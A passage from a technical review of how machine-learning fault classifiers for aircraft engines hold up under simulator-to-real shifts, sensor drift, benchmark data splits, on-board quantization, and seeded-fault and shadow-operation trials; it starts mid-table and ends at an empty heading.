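| The fault adds a third less | 43% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Faults become ten times rarer | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The third row is the most misleading because the classifier misses 39 percent of the faults, yet a maintenance department would see few alarms, most of them real, and might conclude that the system had improved. Engineers can use the test results and the formula for precision to correct for a change in prevalence, but for the other changes they also need to know how the readings will change.

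### Simulators and sensors

A simulator leaves out or approximates some of the physics, so its healthy readings differ from those of a real engine. *RealPDEBench* (2026) compares models trained on simulated data with the same models trained on real measurements, for physical systems other than engines. When both versions were tested on the same real data, training on real measurements reduced the error by 9 to 79 percent, even though the simulations used matching physical parameters.

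Developers often check simulators loosely. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* supports the realism of its simulated faults by showing that their patterns, such as falling engine speed and oil pressure after an engine failure, agree with published descriptions. This check would expose a reading that moves in the wrong direction, but not one that moves by half the right amount. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) lists the assumptions behind training on simulated data, including that the simulator's physics captures the relevant degradation mechanisms. Testing a classifier on data from the same simulator cannot check that assumption.

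Sensors also change with age. A pressure transducer may drift for months until a mechanic replaces it and the readings jump back. A classifier that has never trained on sensor faults can classify the drift as engine wear and the replacement as a sudden fault or repair. Hrncir and Hickenbottom (2024), in *A Practical Example of Applying Machine Learning to a Real Turbofan Engine*, report that a failing oil pressure sensor on Honeywell's HTF7000 business-jet engine often drifts or shifts before the engine's controller detects the fault.

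Small drifts are hard to catch. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tested a method on the simulated turbofan data of Bolemant and Noethen. Models trained on healthy data from 140 engines predicted each of 14 sensors from the other 13 and four operating variables. The method flagged 36.9 percent of the 10,707 test rows with a drifting or shifted sensor and identified the right sensor in 89.4 percent of those, so it correctly diagnosed only about a third of the faulty rows. Many of the missed rows may come from the start of a drift, when the error is still small. The four operating variables were always correct in this experiment, but an airline cannot count on that.

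Readings can also drop out or jump briefly to an impossible value. If the software fills a gap with the last good reading, the classifier receives a flat line that no healthy engine produces. Developers often remove records with these faults before testing. Lin and colleagues discarded flights with missing variables or corrupted sensor data when they built Pneuma, so scores on it apply only to flights with complete records, while an installed system also has to handle flights with missing or corrupted data.

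### Flights, engines and repairs

Changes in flight conditions usually affect sensor readings more than faults do. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* used principal component analysis, which ranks patterns of variation from largest to smallest, on data from flights by Cessna 172 training aircraft. The signs of faults appeared in the 12th to 18th patterns. A classifier trained without data from a flight phase may therefore mistake the large, normal changes in that phase for a fault. N-CMAPSS, for example, has no data from below 10,000 feet, so a classifier trained on it would first receive takeoff data in service. Deliberately leaving out a phase can also cause a classifier to miss faults. The model in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* receives one average per sensor from each cruise, so it misses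 faults that show only during acceleration.

Normal wear gradually changes an engine's sensor readings. Dirt and erosion reduce the compressor's efficiency over thousands of flights, so the engine burns more fuel for the same thrust. If most of the training engines were young, the false-alarm rate will gradually rise above the rate measured at installation as the fleet ages.

Differences between individual machines can be as large as the effect of wear. Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, studied the compressors that supply cabin air on airliners. They judged condition mainly by the surge margin, the distance from the point at which the airflow becomes unstable. The margin is low in climb and cruise and high in descent, and its normal variation was about as large as its total decline over thousands of flight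 hours. Compressors in different positions on the same aircraft also started with different surge margins, so the same value could come from a nearly new compressor in one position and a nearly worn-out one in another.

Maintenance can quickly reverse years of engine wear. This can cause a false alarm and leave the classifier comparing the repaired engine with a baseline that no longer applies. Most simulated data sets don't include repairs, so they can't be used to test for these problems. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026) provides one that does, with more than 500 simulated engine histories in which components wear at changing speeds and maintenance can occur.

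### Late labels and unknown faults

Labels taken from maintenance logs are sometimes wrong, and in service they also arrive late. An airline learns whether an alarm was real only when a mechanic inspects the engine, and it may learn of a missed fault only when the part fails. A classifier's error rates can therefore change months before the maintenance records show it.

Some faults in service will be missing from the training data. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) formally defines this problem as one in which the training data contain one healthy class and *k* − 1 known faults, while the test data also contain *u* faults absent from training. An ordinary classifier has to choose one of its *k* labels, so it labels a new fault as either healthy or a known fault. Cross-validation cannot measure this error if every fault type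 appears in both training and test folds. Engineers can measure it by leaving each fault type out of the training data in turn and checking how the model labels examples of that fault.

### Pneuma: nine faults from airline service

Pneuma contains 71,451 flights by Airbus A320 and A321 and Boeing 777 and 787 aircraft, recorded between December 2021 and June 2026. The faults are in the bleed-air system, which takes compressed air from the engines for uses such as cabin pressure, or in the electric compressors that do this job on the 787. Lin and colleagues took the faults from maintenance logs and sorted them into nine scenarios. Each flight consists of the readings around four transitions: taxi to takeoff, takeoff to climb, climb to cruise, and cruise to descent.

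The researchers evaluated each method by its precision at 10 percent recall. They ranked all test flights by the method's score and went down the list until they had included a tenth of the warning flights, which are the last 100 flights before a fault. Precision is the share of flights up to that point that were warning flights. They chose 10 percent recall because ten flagged flights out of 100 would give an airline enough time to plan a repair.

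Ranking the flights at random would give a precision about equal to the share of warning flights. The table compares that share with the scores of VSFormer, the best classifier overall, and Anomaly Transformer, the best of the detectors trained only on healthy flights. Each share is for the whole scenario, but the test sets should have a similar mix.

| Aircraft and fault | Flights | Share of warning flights | Best classifier | Best healthy-only detector |
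|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320, sensing line | 7,259 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| A320, high-pressure valve | 8,681 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| A320, pressure-regulating valve | 8,041 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| A320, duct leak | 7,550 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| A320, regulating-valve leak | 7,417 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| A321, sensing line | 8,894 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| A321, duct leak | 8,052 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
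| 787, cabin air compressor | 9,157 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 777, regulating and shutoff valve | 6,400 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Mean | | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The classifier's precision ranged from 0.29 to 1.00, and on the 787 it was hardly better than a random ranking. The healthy-only detector learns to reconstruct healthy flights and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of a fault. It did worse than random in two scenarios. Lin and colleagues attribute its weakness to the wide variation among healthy flights, which partly overlaps with the faint early symptoms of a fault.

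The high scores are much less impressive given how Lin and colleagues split the data, which the appendix describes. For each fault event, they put the flights in date order and used the first 70 percent for training and the rest for validation and testing. This prevents the model from training on later flights than it is tested on. But it also means that the model trains on about the first 70 warning flights before a fault and is tested on some of the last 30 before the same fault. The test flights come from the same aircraft with the same defect a few weeks later, when the symptoms are probably strongest. An installed classifier would have to recognise a fault on an aircraft whose earlier warning flights nobody had labelled.

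VSFormer's perfect score on the A320 sensing line is weak evidence that it would find the next sensing-line fault, partly because the score rests on few flights. Other published scores for that line include 0.955 and 0.913, which are 21 correct flags out of 22 and out of 23, so VSFormer's score means that its 21 highest-ranked flights were all warning flights. Those flights could all belong to one or two faults, because the measure pools the flights from every event. On the A321 sensing line, four of the nine classifiers scored 1.00, but another scored 0.11.

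The low scores are more informative, because the classifiers failed despite this advantage. The split probably also exaggerates the gap between the classifiers and the healthy-only detectors, which never trained on warning flights and so could not learn to recognise a particular fault event. Keeping all flights from each fault event on the same side of the split would show how much of the gap remains. The A320 sensing-line data include 1,073 warning flights from about 11 events, which is enough to hold out one event at a time.

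Precision would also fall in service because warning flights are rarer than in the test data. VSFormer's precision of 0.65 on the A320 high-pressure valve corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 2.2 percent. If one flight in 100 were a warning flight, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4 percent. Pneuma leaves out the buffer of flights before each warning period and the 50 flights after each fault event. An airline's classifier would have to label those flights too, which include early wear and the unsettled period after a repair.

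### Honeywell's oil-pressure classifier

Engineers on the ground already use Honeywell's classifier for the HTF7000, which grew out of an algorithm for monitoring the oil pressure sensor. Hrncir and Hickenbottom explain that oil pressure varies greatly with oil temperature and the engine's operating regime, so the algorithm first subtracts the expected pressure. On some engines, the remaining values split into two groups that moved apart over time. The split disappeared after maintenance on the hot section, and inspections showed that a worn carbon seal was the cause. A worn seal settles at random in one of two positions, so the measured pressure jumps between two levels from one takeoff to the next.

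At first, Honeywell replaced only the most worn seals. As it lowered the alarm threshold to catch wear earlier, the algorithm began to flag engines whose oil pressure was erratic for other reasons. One operator opened an engine with few flight hours and found a healthy seal. Honeywell's engineers then trained a support vector machine, called NEOP, to distinguish seal wear from other causes.

The engineers had only a handful of engines with a known other cause. To get more training examples, they cut each engine's history into overlapping windows of 50 takeoffs. The classifier uses five features of each window, including how far the pressure jumps between consecutive takeoffs. Because windows from the same engine are not independent, the engineers chose a coarser boundary between the classes, even though this reduced accuracy somewhat. The coarser boundary reduces overfitting but adds no evidence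 about new engines. If there were five engines with a known other cause and the classifier labelled all of them correctly, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on its success rate with such engines would still be only 55 percent.

Hrncir and Hickenbottom illustrate the classifier with four cases and give no error rates. In one, long gaps in the data made the classifier attribute pressure shifts to another cause, although the seal was worn. Reviewers recognised the gaps and relied on the output from the unaffected periods. In another, the label switched back and forth because occasional outliers interrupted a pattern of normal wear. The reviewers could interpret both cases because they saw the classifier's score plotted over time. A system that showed only the latest label would have given them no sign that the label was unreliable.

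The review team looks at the results once or twice a week, and the classifier is the key factor in about 90 percent of its decisions on whether to open an engine. This figure doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. If the team leaves an engine closed because the classifier blames something other than the seal, nobody inspects the seal, and a wrong label may be discovered only if the seal fails. Opening a few of these engines at random would let Honeywell estimate how often the label is wrong.

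### Baselines for each engine and correction for flight conditions

Both counter-measures replace a raw reading with its difference from an expected value. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree* fits a regression of each sensor on the flight conditions to an engine's early flights and subtracts the prediction from later readings. It then smooths the differences,

*s*ₙ = 0.25 *r*ₙ + 0.75 *s*ₙ₋₁

where *r*ₙ is the difference on flight *n*. After a sudden fault, the smoothed value covers 58 percent of the change in three flights and 90 percent in eight.

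Lin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that an aircraft's own history helps. They gave three large forecasting models between 2 and 12 of the preceding flights as examples, and all three predicted the next flight's readings better each time the number of flights increased. But a baseline also includes any fault present when the engineers set it, and it goes out of date after maintenance. Honeywell's algorithm treats sudden shifts in oil pressure as maintenance adjustments and removes them. A sudden fault could cause the same kind of shift, so checking the maintenance log before resetting a baseline is safer.

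Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, measured how much correcting for flight conditions improves predictions of remaining life. He standardised each sensor separately within each of the six operating conditions of FD002 and FD004. The typical error of a tree-based model fell from 29.2 to 28.2 flights on FD002 and from 30.4 to 29.1 on FD004. On FD002, however, the model's NASA score worsened with eight of ten random seeds. That score's penalty grows exponentially with the size of an error and is steeper for overestimates of remaining life.

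Adeel then gave the model uncorrected readings, the operating condition, and the engine's history in that condition. The error on FD004 was 28.1 flights, slightly lower than with the correction, though the difference may be due to chance. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from comparing readings taken in the same operating condition.

The gains were small partly because the test engines fly in the same six conditions as the training engines, so there was little shift to remove. Correction helped far more in Turney and Halasz's test on the J85 engine, where the weather differed between training and test runs. A correction is least reliable when an engine flies outside the conditions used to fit it. It also depends on the sensors that measure those conditions, so if the inlet temperature sensor drifts, every reading corrected with it shifts too.

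### Tests with injected noise and dropouts

Engineers can corrupt recorded data on purpose and count how many of the classifier's labels change. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) tested a classifier of faults in aerospace electrical systems this way, adding random noise to the test data at several strengths. Accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased. The training data also contained added noise, so the model was prepared for this kind of disturbance.

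Random noise is the mildest test, because it differs from one reading to the next and largely averages out. Over a window of 30 readings, noise of one standard deviation shifts the mean by only about 0.18 standard deviations, while a sensor offset of the same size shifts it by one standard deviation. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) covers more of what happens in service. It adds noise, drift, stuck readings or missing data to a model's input, one at a time, and keeps the correct answer unchanged. It reports the error on clean data, the error under the worst type of corruption, and the difference between them. A fault classifier could be tested the same way, with detection and false-alarm rates reported for each type and size of corruption.

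The protocol excludes both combinations of faults and feedback through a control system. Corrupting a recording after the flight cannot reproduce how an engine's controller reacts to a false reading.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also have the option of giving no label. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses two rules for this. With *d*₁ the distance from an input to the nearest known class, *d*₂ the distance to the second nearest and σ the spread of the nearest class, the input counts as unknown if

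*d*₁/*d*₂ > 0.3 or *d*₁ > 3σ

The first rule rejects inputs that lie between two classes, and the second rejects inputs far from every class. For example, the first rule accepts an input at distance 1 from the nearest class and 5 from the next nearest, but rejects one at distances 2 and 5.

The researchers chose the limit of 0.3 from a sensitivity analysis on laboratory bearing data, so it may not suit engines. The second limit could also cause many false rejections. A normally distributed reading lies more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27 percent of the time. That would be 270 of 100,000 healthy flights, more than the 100 false alarms in the rare-fault example.

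Rejection cannot separate a new fault from a new but harmless flight condition, since both lie far from the training data. If an airline opens a route to a very hot airport, the classifier may label all its healthy engines "unknown" there. Rejection also misses new faults that resemble a known condition. A person should review the data from each rejected flight, as Honeywell's reviewers do. Engineers should test the rejection rule on whole fault types that they left out of both training and the choice of its limits.

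### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation uses data from the new setting, usually without labels, to adjust a model trained elsewhere. Some methods penalise the model for any difference between its average internal features on the two data sets. Others train a second network to tell the two data sets apart and adjust the model until the second network no longer can.

*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Wang, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) compares eight domain adaptation methods with a model without adaptation. All used the same basic network, and they predicted remaining life rather than identifying faults.

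| Data | Transfers tested | Mean error without adaptation | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS | 12 | 36.4 flights | 21.9 | 41.0 |
| N-CMAPSS | 6 | 24.0 flights | 15.8 | 20.3 |

Adaptation reduces error substantially on average, but it sometimes increases it. In one N-CMAPSS transfer, the model without adaptation had an error of 9.4 flights, and all eight adaptation methods had larger errors, from 9.9 to 12.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two data sets were already similar, or that the methods aligned the model with noise. The method with the lowest average error on C-MAPSS increased the error on another N-CMAPSS transfer from 25.9 flights to 29.1. An airline without labelled faults from its own fleet could not tell whether adaptation had helped or hurt. The source and target data were also simulated in every transfer, so the benchmark does not measure how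 well a model transfers from a simulator to a real engine.

Differences in how common faults are cause a further problem. If half the training engines are faulty but nearly all the airline's engines are healthy, a method that forces the two sets of features to match will push the features of many healthy engines towards those of faulty ones. Wang and colleagues note that real target data often come only from healthy engines. Some newer methods therefore align healthy and worn stages separately, but this requires first identifying which stage each engine is in.

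Adapting continuously to live data can also hide a fault. Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, tested this on data from two industrial rigs that pump mixtures such as air and water through pipes. One method, AdaBN, recalculates the model's scaling constants from each new batch of data. If the batch comes from a faulty machine, the fault becomes part of what the model treats as normal. For an air leak, F1 fell from 0.62 without adaptation to 0.36 with AdaBN, but accuracy stayed at 0.81 and so did not reveal the drop.

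Sun and Fink avoid this by adapting only to the control variables, such as the flow of air and water into the rig, and never to the sensor readings that might reveal a fault. Their method raised F1 for the air leak to 0.76. It helped little with a blocked separator inlet in one steady run, where F1 was 0.34, compared with 0.32 without adaptation. On an engine, the method could adapt to altitude and airspeed but not to fuel flow, because the controller adds fuel to make up for a worn compressor, and adapting to that would hide the wear.

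Tests on airline data suggest that adjusting a model to each unit can reduce its errors but still leave large ones. Zhang and colleagues first trained a model to predict remaining life on two cabin-air compressors that had lasted 6,900 and 6,300 flight hours. Its mean error was 128 hours on a compressor that lasted 6,600 hours on another aircraft, but 1,952 hours on one that lasted 11,300 hours. When they estimated each compressor's lifetime from the early decline in its surge margin and switched to a different type of model, the second error fell to 761 hours.

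When Zhang and colleagues left out each of 18 compressors in turn, the adjusted model's mean error was 412 hours, compared with 1,276 for the original. But the adjusted model was worse than the original for two compressors, and its error was above 800 hours for four. Three of those four had an unsteady early trend, which is a poor basis for estimating a lifetime. They also converted the predictions to hours using each compressor's true lifetime, which an airline would not know in advance, so the errors in service would probably be larger.

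There is less evidence for transfer between aircraft types. *Leveraging Large Self-Supervised Time-Series Models for Transferable Diagnosis* (2025) applies a pretrained model to bleed-air faults on the Airbus A330 and on the C919, a newer Chinese airliner with little data. In two C919 fault cases, the measured temperatures clearly differed from those predicted for a healthy system. Two detected faults give little indication of how many others the model would miss.

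According to *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026), better algorithms alone will not solve the problem that machines keep entering conditions nobody anticipated. Adapting a model requires representative data from the new conditions, and training on many conditions helps only if they are varied enough. Each round of adaptation also produces a model that differs from the one engineers tested. After every update, engineers can rerun the model on a fixed set of recordings with known faults to check that it still detects them.

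## Moving the classifier to on-board hardware and trialling it on engines

Engineers usually build and test a fault classifier on a workstation, where a script reads complete recordings from disk. On the aircraft, a small processor receives the readings one at a time, and programmers often have to rewrite the code in another language. The program that runs on the aircraft is therefore rarely the one that engineers scored during development, and the two can label the same flight differently even if the engine behaves exactly as it did in the training data. Engineers check for this by replaying recordings through both versions.

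### Preparing the inputs on board

Many differences arise before any data reach the model. *LiteInception* rescales each sensor channel to between 0 and 1, using its lowest and highest readings. An on-board version has to store those two readings from the training data. If a programmer used the extremes of the current flight instead, the scaled numbers would still look plausible, but an engine that ran 20 degrees too hot throughout would have the same scaled temperatures as a healthy one. A unit mix-up is easier to notice, because a temperature in Celsius scaled with constants in kelvin falls far outside the normal range.

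The sampling rate can change too. A window of 30 readings covers 30 seconds at one reading a second but only 0.3 seconds at 100 a second, so a model trained on the slower data would receive windows in which almost nothing changes. Canè, Brunelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-driven Approach for Enhanced On-Board Fault Diagnosis to Support Euro 7*, trained fault classifiers for a diesel hybrid van on data sampled once a second and ran them every 10 milliseconds. The mismatch should do little harm there because each classifier uses readings from a single moment.

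Sensors also report at slightly different times. Suppose an engine accelerates from 60 to 100 percent of its core speed in five seconds. If the speed reading arrives a quarter of a second later than the temperatures, the speed matched with each set of temperatures is 2 percentage points too low. That error is as large as the changes caused by some of the faults the classifier is meant to find. Engineers can line up the channels in a recording afterwards, but the on-board unit has to do it as the data arrive.

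A live unit also has no access to later readings. Graves and colleagues divided their simulated flights into climb, cruise and descent by smoothing the changes in altitude and applying a threshold. On a recording, the smoothing can average readings from before and after each moment, but an on-board unit has only the earlier ones. Its smoothed value would lag, so it would count the start of the cruise as climb. Graves and colleagues' best classifier used only cruise data, so on board it would start late and could also receive some readings from the start of the descent. *LiteInception* needs the whole flight before it can run, because it stretches or shrinks each one to 2,048 time steps, and its developers intend it for diagnosis after landing.

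### Rounding near the alarm threshold

Workstations usually store each number in 32 or 64 bits. A small processor may use 8-bit whole numbers, which take less memory and are faster to multiply. Suppose a classifier multiplies three readings, expressed in standard deviations from normal, by three weights and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 3.09. The unit stores the weights in steps of 1/128 and the readings in steps of 1/16:

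| Sensor | Weight | Weight on the unit | Reading | Reading on the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 77/128 | 2.48 | 40/16 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 82/128 | 1.54 | 25/16 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 61/128 | 1.23 | 20/16 |

The workstation calculates

0.60 × 2.48 + 0.64 × 1.54 + 0.48 × 1.23 = 3.064

and raises no alarm. The unit calculates

(77 × 40 + 82 × 25 + 61 × 20) / (128 × 16) = 6,350 / 2,048 = 3.101

and raises one.

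Such disagreements are rare. If the noise in the three sensors is independent, the classifier has the same 0.1 percent false-alarm rate as the rare-fault example, and rounding changes the label of about 5 healthy cases in 100,000. Rounding adds about as many false alarms as it removes, so the false-alarm rate hardly changes. A unit that labels 20 readings a second would still disagree with the workstation about seven times on a two-hour flight.

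Overflow is more dangerous. In this format the largest possible reading is just under 8. Unless the programmer caps readings at that limit, a reading of 9 wraps round to −7, so the unit treats an extremely hot engine as extremely cold and raises no alarm. Replaying healthy flights would not reveal the mistake, because healthy engines never produce such readings.

### Memory and run time

Canè and colleagues loaded three classifiers onto a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap general-purpose computer, and timed them. Each had to finish within 10 milliseconds, a common time step for engine control units.

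| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out simulated data | Average run time | Longest run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 98.5% | 0.3 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Ensemble of 455 trees | 99.0% | 1.9 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Neural network | 98.7% | 0.5 ms | 1.2 ms |

The ensemble is slightly more accurate than the neural network, but with up to 655 splits in each tree, it may have to store nearly 300,000 comparisons. The neural network has only about 9,400 weights.

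The classifier may sometimes take longer to run than it ever did in a trial. The network does the same arithmetic every time, so the variation in its run time probably came from the computer's operating system and other tasks. An engine unit also runs other tasks, often on a slower processor. Engineers should therefore time the classifier on the unit with everything else running, and decide what the unit does when a diagnosis takes too long. For example, it could skip that diagnosis and record that it did.

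*LiteInception* is a cut-down version of InceptionTime, an established network for classifying time series. Each layer of the original runs three filters of different lengths side by side, along with a branch that picks out local peaks. The developers kept only the shortest filter and the peak branch. This table compares both with a plain convolutional network on the task of naming one of 19 faults:

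| Network | Parameters | CPU time per flight | GPU time per flight | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 2,159,000 | 52.4 ms | 1.31 ms | 128 MB | 80.4% |
| *LiteInception* | 639,000 | 6.4 ms | 1.02 ms | 89 MB | 77.0% |
| Plain convolutional network | 748,000 | 1.8 ms | 0.43 ms | 101 MB | 74.8% |

The plain network has more parameters than *LiteInception* but runs more than three times as fast on the CPU, so parameter count is a poor guide to run time. The cut-down network is eight times as fast as the original on a CPU but only 1.3 times as fast on a GPU. Its developers worked on a server with a high-end GPU and give no timings for an embedded board, so its speed on an aircraft is unknown.

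A post-flight tool also probably does not need the extra speed. The developers expect a diagnosis during a stop of 30 to 60 minutes, and the full network takes a twentieth of a second. The smaller network makes more sense where memory is short, or if developers later adapt it to run during flight.

The network that decides whether a flight is faulty is a larger variant with 933,000 parameters. It missed 16.8 percent of the faulty flights. Its precision of 80.5 percent and the mix of flights in the data imply that it also flagged about 19 percent of the healthy ones, far too many for a fleet in which faults are rare. The developers scored the two networks separately. If the networks' errors are independent, together they would find and correctly name about 64 percent of faults.

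The developers also tried training the second network on both the true labels and the outputs of the larger InceptionTime model. Recall averaged 75.8 percent over ten runs, compared with 73.5 percent for the single run without this step, while precision fell from 77.9 to 75.2 percent. F1 stayed about the same, so the method shifts the balance between the two kinds of error without improving the network overall.

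### Replaying recordings through both versions

In a parity test, engineers feed the same recordings to the workstation version of the classifier and to the on-board unit. They should compare the two at every stage, from the scaled inputs to the score and label, because two mistakes can cancel out on one recording but not on another. If the scaled inputs differ, engineers should resolve that before examining the model.

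A good acceptance rule limits the difference between the on-board and workstation scores, to 0.06 in the rounding example, and requires identical labels whenever the workstation's score is further than that from the threshold. Requiring identical labels on every reading is too strict, because a correct 8-bit version would fail on the seven readings per flight mentioned above. The overall share of matching labels is a poor criterion, because a unit that never raised an alarm would agree with the workstation on 99.9 percent of healthy flights in the rare-fault example.

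The recordings should include cases that rarely occur in a tidy data set:

- every fault type, at sizes that put the score close to the threshold
- readings far outside the normal range, to reveal overflow
- missing and frozen sensors
- a restart in mid-flight, which empties the unit's windows and running averages
- a jump in the clock, or messages that arrive in the wrong order

Parity shows only that the programmers copied the classifier faithfully, including any mistakes in the workstation version's preprocessing.

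### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

Unlike a replayed recording, the simulated engine and controller in a hardware-in-the-loop test can react to a false sensor reading. The test also puts the unit under realistic load, with messages arriving at their normal rate from several sources at once. SpaceRef's *Virtual Propulsion System Meets Real-Time Diagnostic System* describes an early NASA example in which flight-class computers diagnosed faults in real time from the sensor readings of a simulated spacecraft propulsion system.

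Canè and colleagues' classifiers use 11 differences between measured and expected values, plus engine speed and requested load, to classify an engine as healthy or as having one of six faults. They built the classifiers into a van's control-unit software and ran it with a simulated vehicle, then measured run time separately on a Raspberry Pi. They left a test combining the simulated vehicle and the Raspberry Pi for later.

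The new simulated drives were harder to classify than the held-out data, which came from the same drives as the training data. On a healthy drive with hard acceleration, the three classifiers gave the right label 87.8 to 93.1 percent of the time. At 100 labels a second, that is 7 to 12 false labels every second. To suppress them, the software reports the most common label from the past 10 seconds. With this vote, the software raised no false alarms on the two healthy drives in the test. Those drives last 40 minutes in total, so by the 3/*n* rule the result excludes only rates above about 4.5 false alarms an hour.

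Like a persistence rule, the vote delays real alarms. If the classifier labels a share *p* of the moments after a fault begins correctly and calls the rest healthy, the fault gains a majority after 5/*p* seconds, which is 5 seconds for a perfect classifier and 10 for one that is right half the time. If the correct labels are spread evenly, a classifier that is right less than half the time would never raise the alarm.

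In practice, the classifiers' detections came in runs. On one drive, they flagged a clogged valve in the system that returns exhaust gas to the engine only 14 to 16 percent of the time, yet the vote still reported the fault. The clog has an effect only when the control unit signals the valve to open further than the clog allows, and the classifiers flagged it almost continuously during those periods.

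These simulations had no realistic sensor noise, and every drive took place at 25 °C. Canè and colleagues warn that noise and sensor errors may strongly affect the results on a real vehicle.

### Seeding faults in a running engine

Engineers can safely seed a gas-path fault by making a healthy part operate incorrectly on command. *Hardware Development for the Controlled Fault Injection into a Turbofan Engine* describes a device that replaces the engine computer's command to a bleed valve with a different one. Operators can gradually move the valve further from its normal schedule and restore it at any time without damaging the engine.

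In NASA's VIPR programme, the test team seeded faults in two bleed valves on an F117 engine. One, at station 2.5, releases air between the two compressors, and the other releases air from the 14th compressor stage, where the pressure is about ten times higher. A typical run held the fan speed steady at a series of levels, then swept it up and down, first slowly and then faster. Rinehart and Simon report these results from the first two test series:

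| Series | Seeded fault | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| VIPR I | Station 2.5 valve open throughout | Correct at steady high power, wrong labels in the fast sweep |
| VIPR II | Station 2.5 valve open throughout | Correct at steady power over a wider range, wrong labels while the speed was changing |
| VIPR I | 14th-stage valve, from the start until 2,600 seconds | Mostly correct at steady power, brief wrong labels between levels |
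| VIPR II | 14th-stage valve, from about 300 seconds | Mostly correct at steady power, but "no fault" twice at low power and briefly a compressor fault |

Rinehart and Simon attribute the better detection in VIPR II to two extra sensors between the compressors. Many engines in service have no sensors there, so the VIPR I results better indicate what an airline could expect.

The correct labels for the 14th-stage valve are weaker evidence than they seem, because that fault's signature came from the VIPR recordings themselves. The fault-free results are also incomplete, because the healthy VIPR II run did not include the power sweeps, where the model was least accurate.

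These findings concern a model-based method, so they do not show how well a trained classifier would do, but they do show where one is likely to struggle. A team could replay the VIPR recordings through a classifier with little effort. Rinehart and Simon recommend starting with a ground tool that ignores transients and reports the fault it diagnosed most often during the flight. The diesel study's vote also picks the most frequent diagnosis, but over 10 seconds rather than a whole flight.

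In the third series, in 2015, the team caused real damage by feeding the engine Mazama ash, which Edwards Air Force Base's *NASA Armstrong leads team to test effects of volcanic ash* describes as consisting largely of glass. According to SpaceDaily's *NASA Studying Volcanic Ash Engine Test Results*, engineers who looked inside afterwards saw erosion in the compressor and glass in the turbine, where the ash had melted into tiny droplets.

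In *Acoustic Detection of Faults and Degradation in a High-Bypass Turbofan Engine*, Boyle describes an attempt to detect these changes with 13 microphones on the ground around the aircraft. The sound spectrum changed as the engine took in more ash. The 14th-stage valve fault was also audible, but the station 2.5 fault was harder to detect. Boyle's explanation is that the pressure there is lower, the valve normally moves with engine power, and its air leaves through a distributed manifold instead of at one point.

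The link with ash is a correlation on one engine. The crew set up and took down the microphones every day, so small differences in their position could explain some of the changes between days. Still, the ash run is a rare example of a real engine wearing out under test with research sensors attached, and it could be a useful test for a classifier trained only on stuck valves and simulated wear.

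### Seeded faults in flight

Drone researchers can deliberately break a part and still fly. Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, used a six-rotor drone, which stays stable when one rotor is damaged, and broke controlled amounts off the blade tips. Their network identified the damaged rotor in more than 99 percent of cases on real flight data.

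Earlier drone studies they review suggest that such a score is unusual. One classifier was right 93 to 99 percent of the time in simulation and 85 to 88 percent in flight tests. Another, trained on both simulated and experimental data, fell from above 99 percent in simulation to 76.3 percent on real indoor flights. Drones are much simpler than turbofans, and their developers can collect data on real faults cheaply. A drop of 10 to 20 points is therefore a reasonable warning for anyone planning to move an engine classifier straight from a simulator to an aircraft.

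### Shadow operation

Seeded-fault tests cover a few conditions on one or two engines. Shadow operation, in which crews and mechanics don't see the unit's output, is the first test of the whole system under the airline's own mix of weather, wear and repairs.

Engineers should be able to reconstruct every decision from the log, so it should record the raw readings as well as the scaled inputs, the score, the label, the software version, and any missing data or late diagnoses. Fifteen channels sampled 20 times a second, at four bytes per reading, produce about 9 megabytes on a two-hour flight, so storage is rarely a reason to leave out the raw data. Engineers can later use the raw data to rerun a flight on the workstation and find out whether a false alarm came from the model or from the unit.

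The number of flights and the range of conditions both determine how long the trial should last. If 20 twin-engine aircraft each fly five times a day, they log 200 engine-flights daily. In 15 days they would collect the 3,000 engine-flights needed to show a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000, provided errors were independent and no false alarm occurred. But 15 days in spring would include no hot summer departures, and the 40 engines would hardly age. A full year covers all the seasons and some engine changes.

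Even a year of shadow operation gives little evidence about missed faults. If one flight in 10,000 has a new fault, the fleet would have about seven in a year, and a classifier that caught all seven could still have a true detection rate as low as 65 percent. Shadow operation is therefore useful mainly for measuring false alarms, and most of the evidence on detection has to come from seeded faults.

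### Checking alarms by inspection

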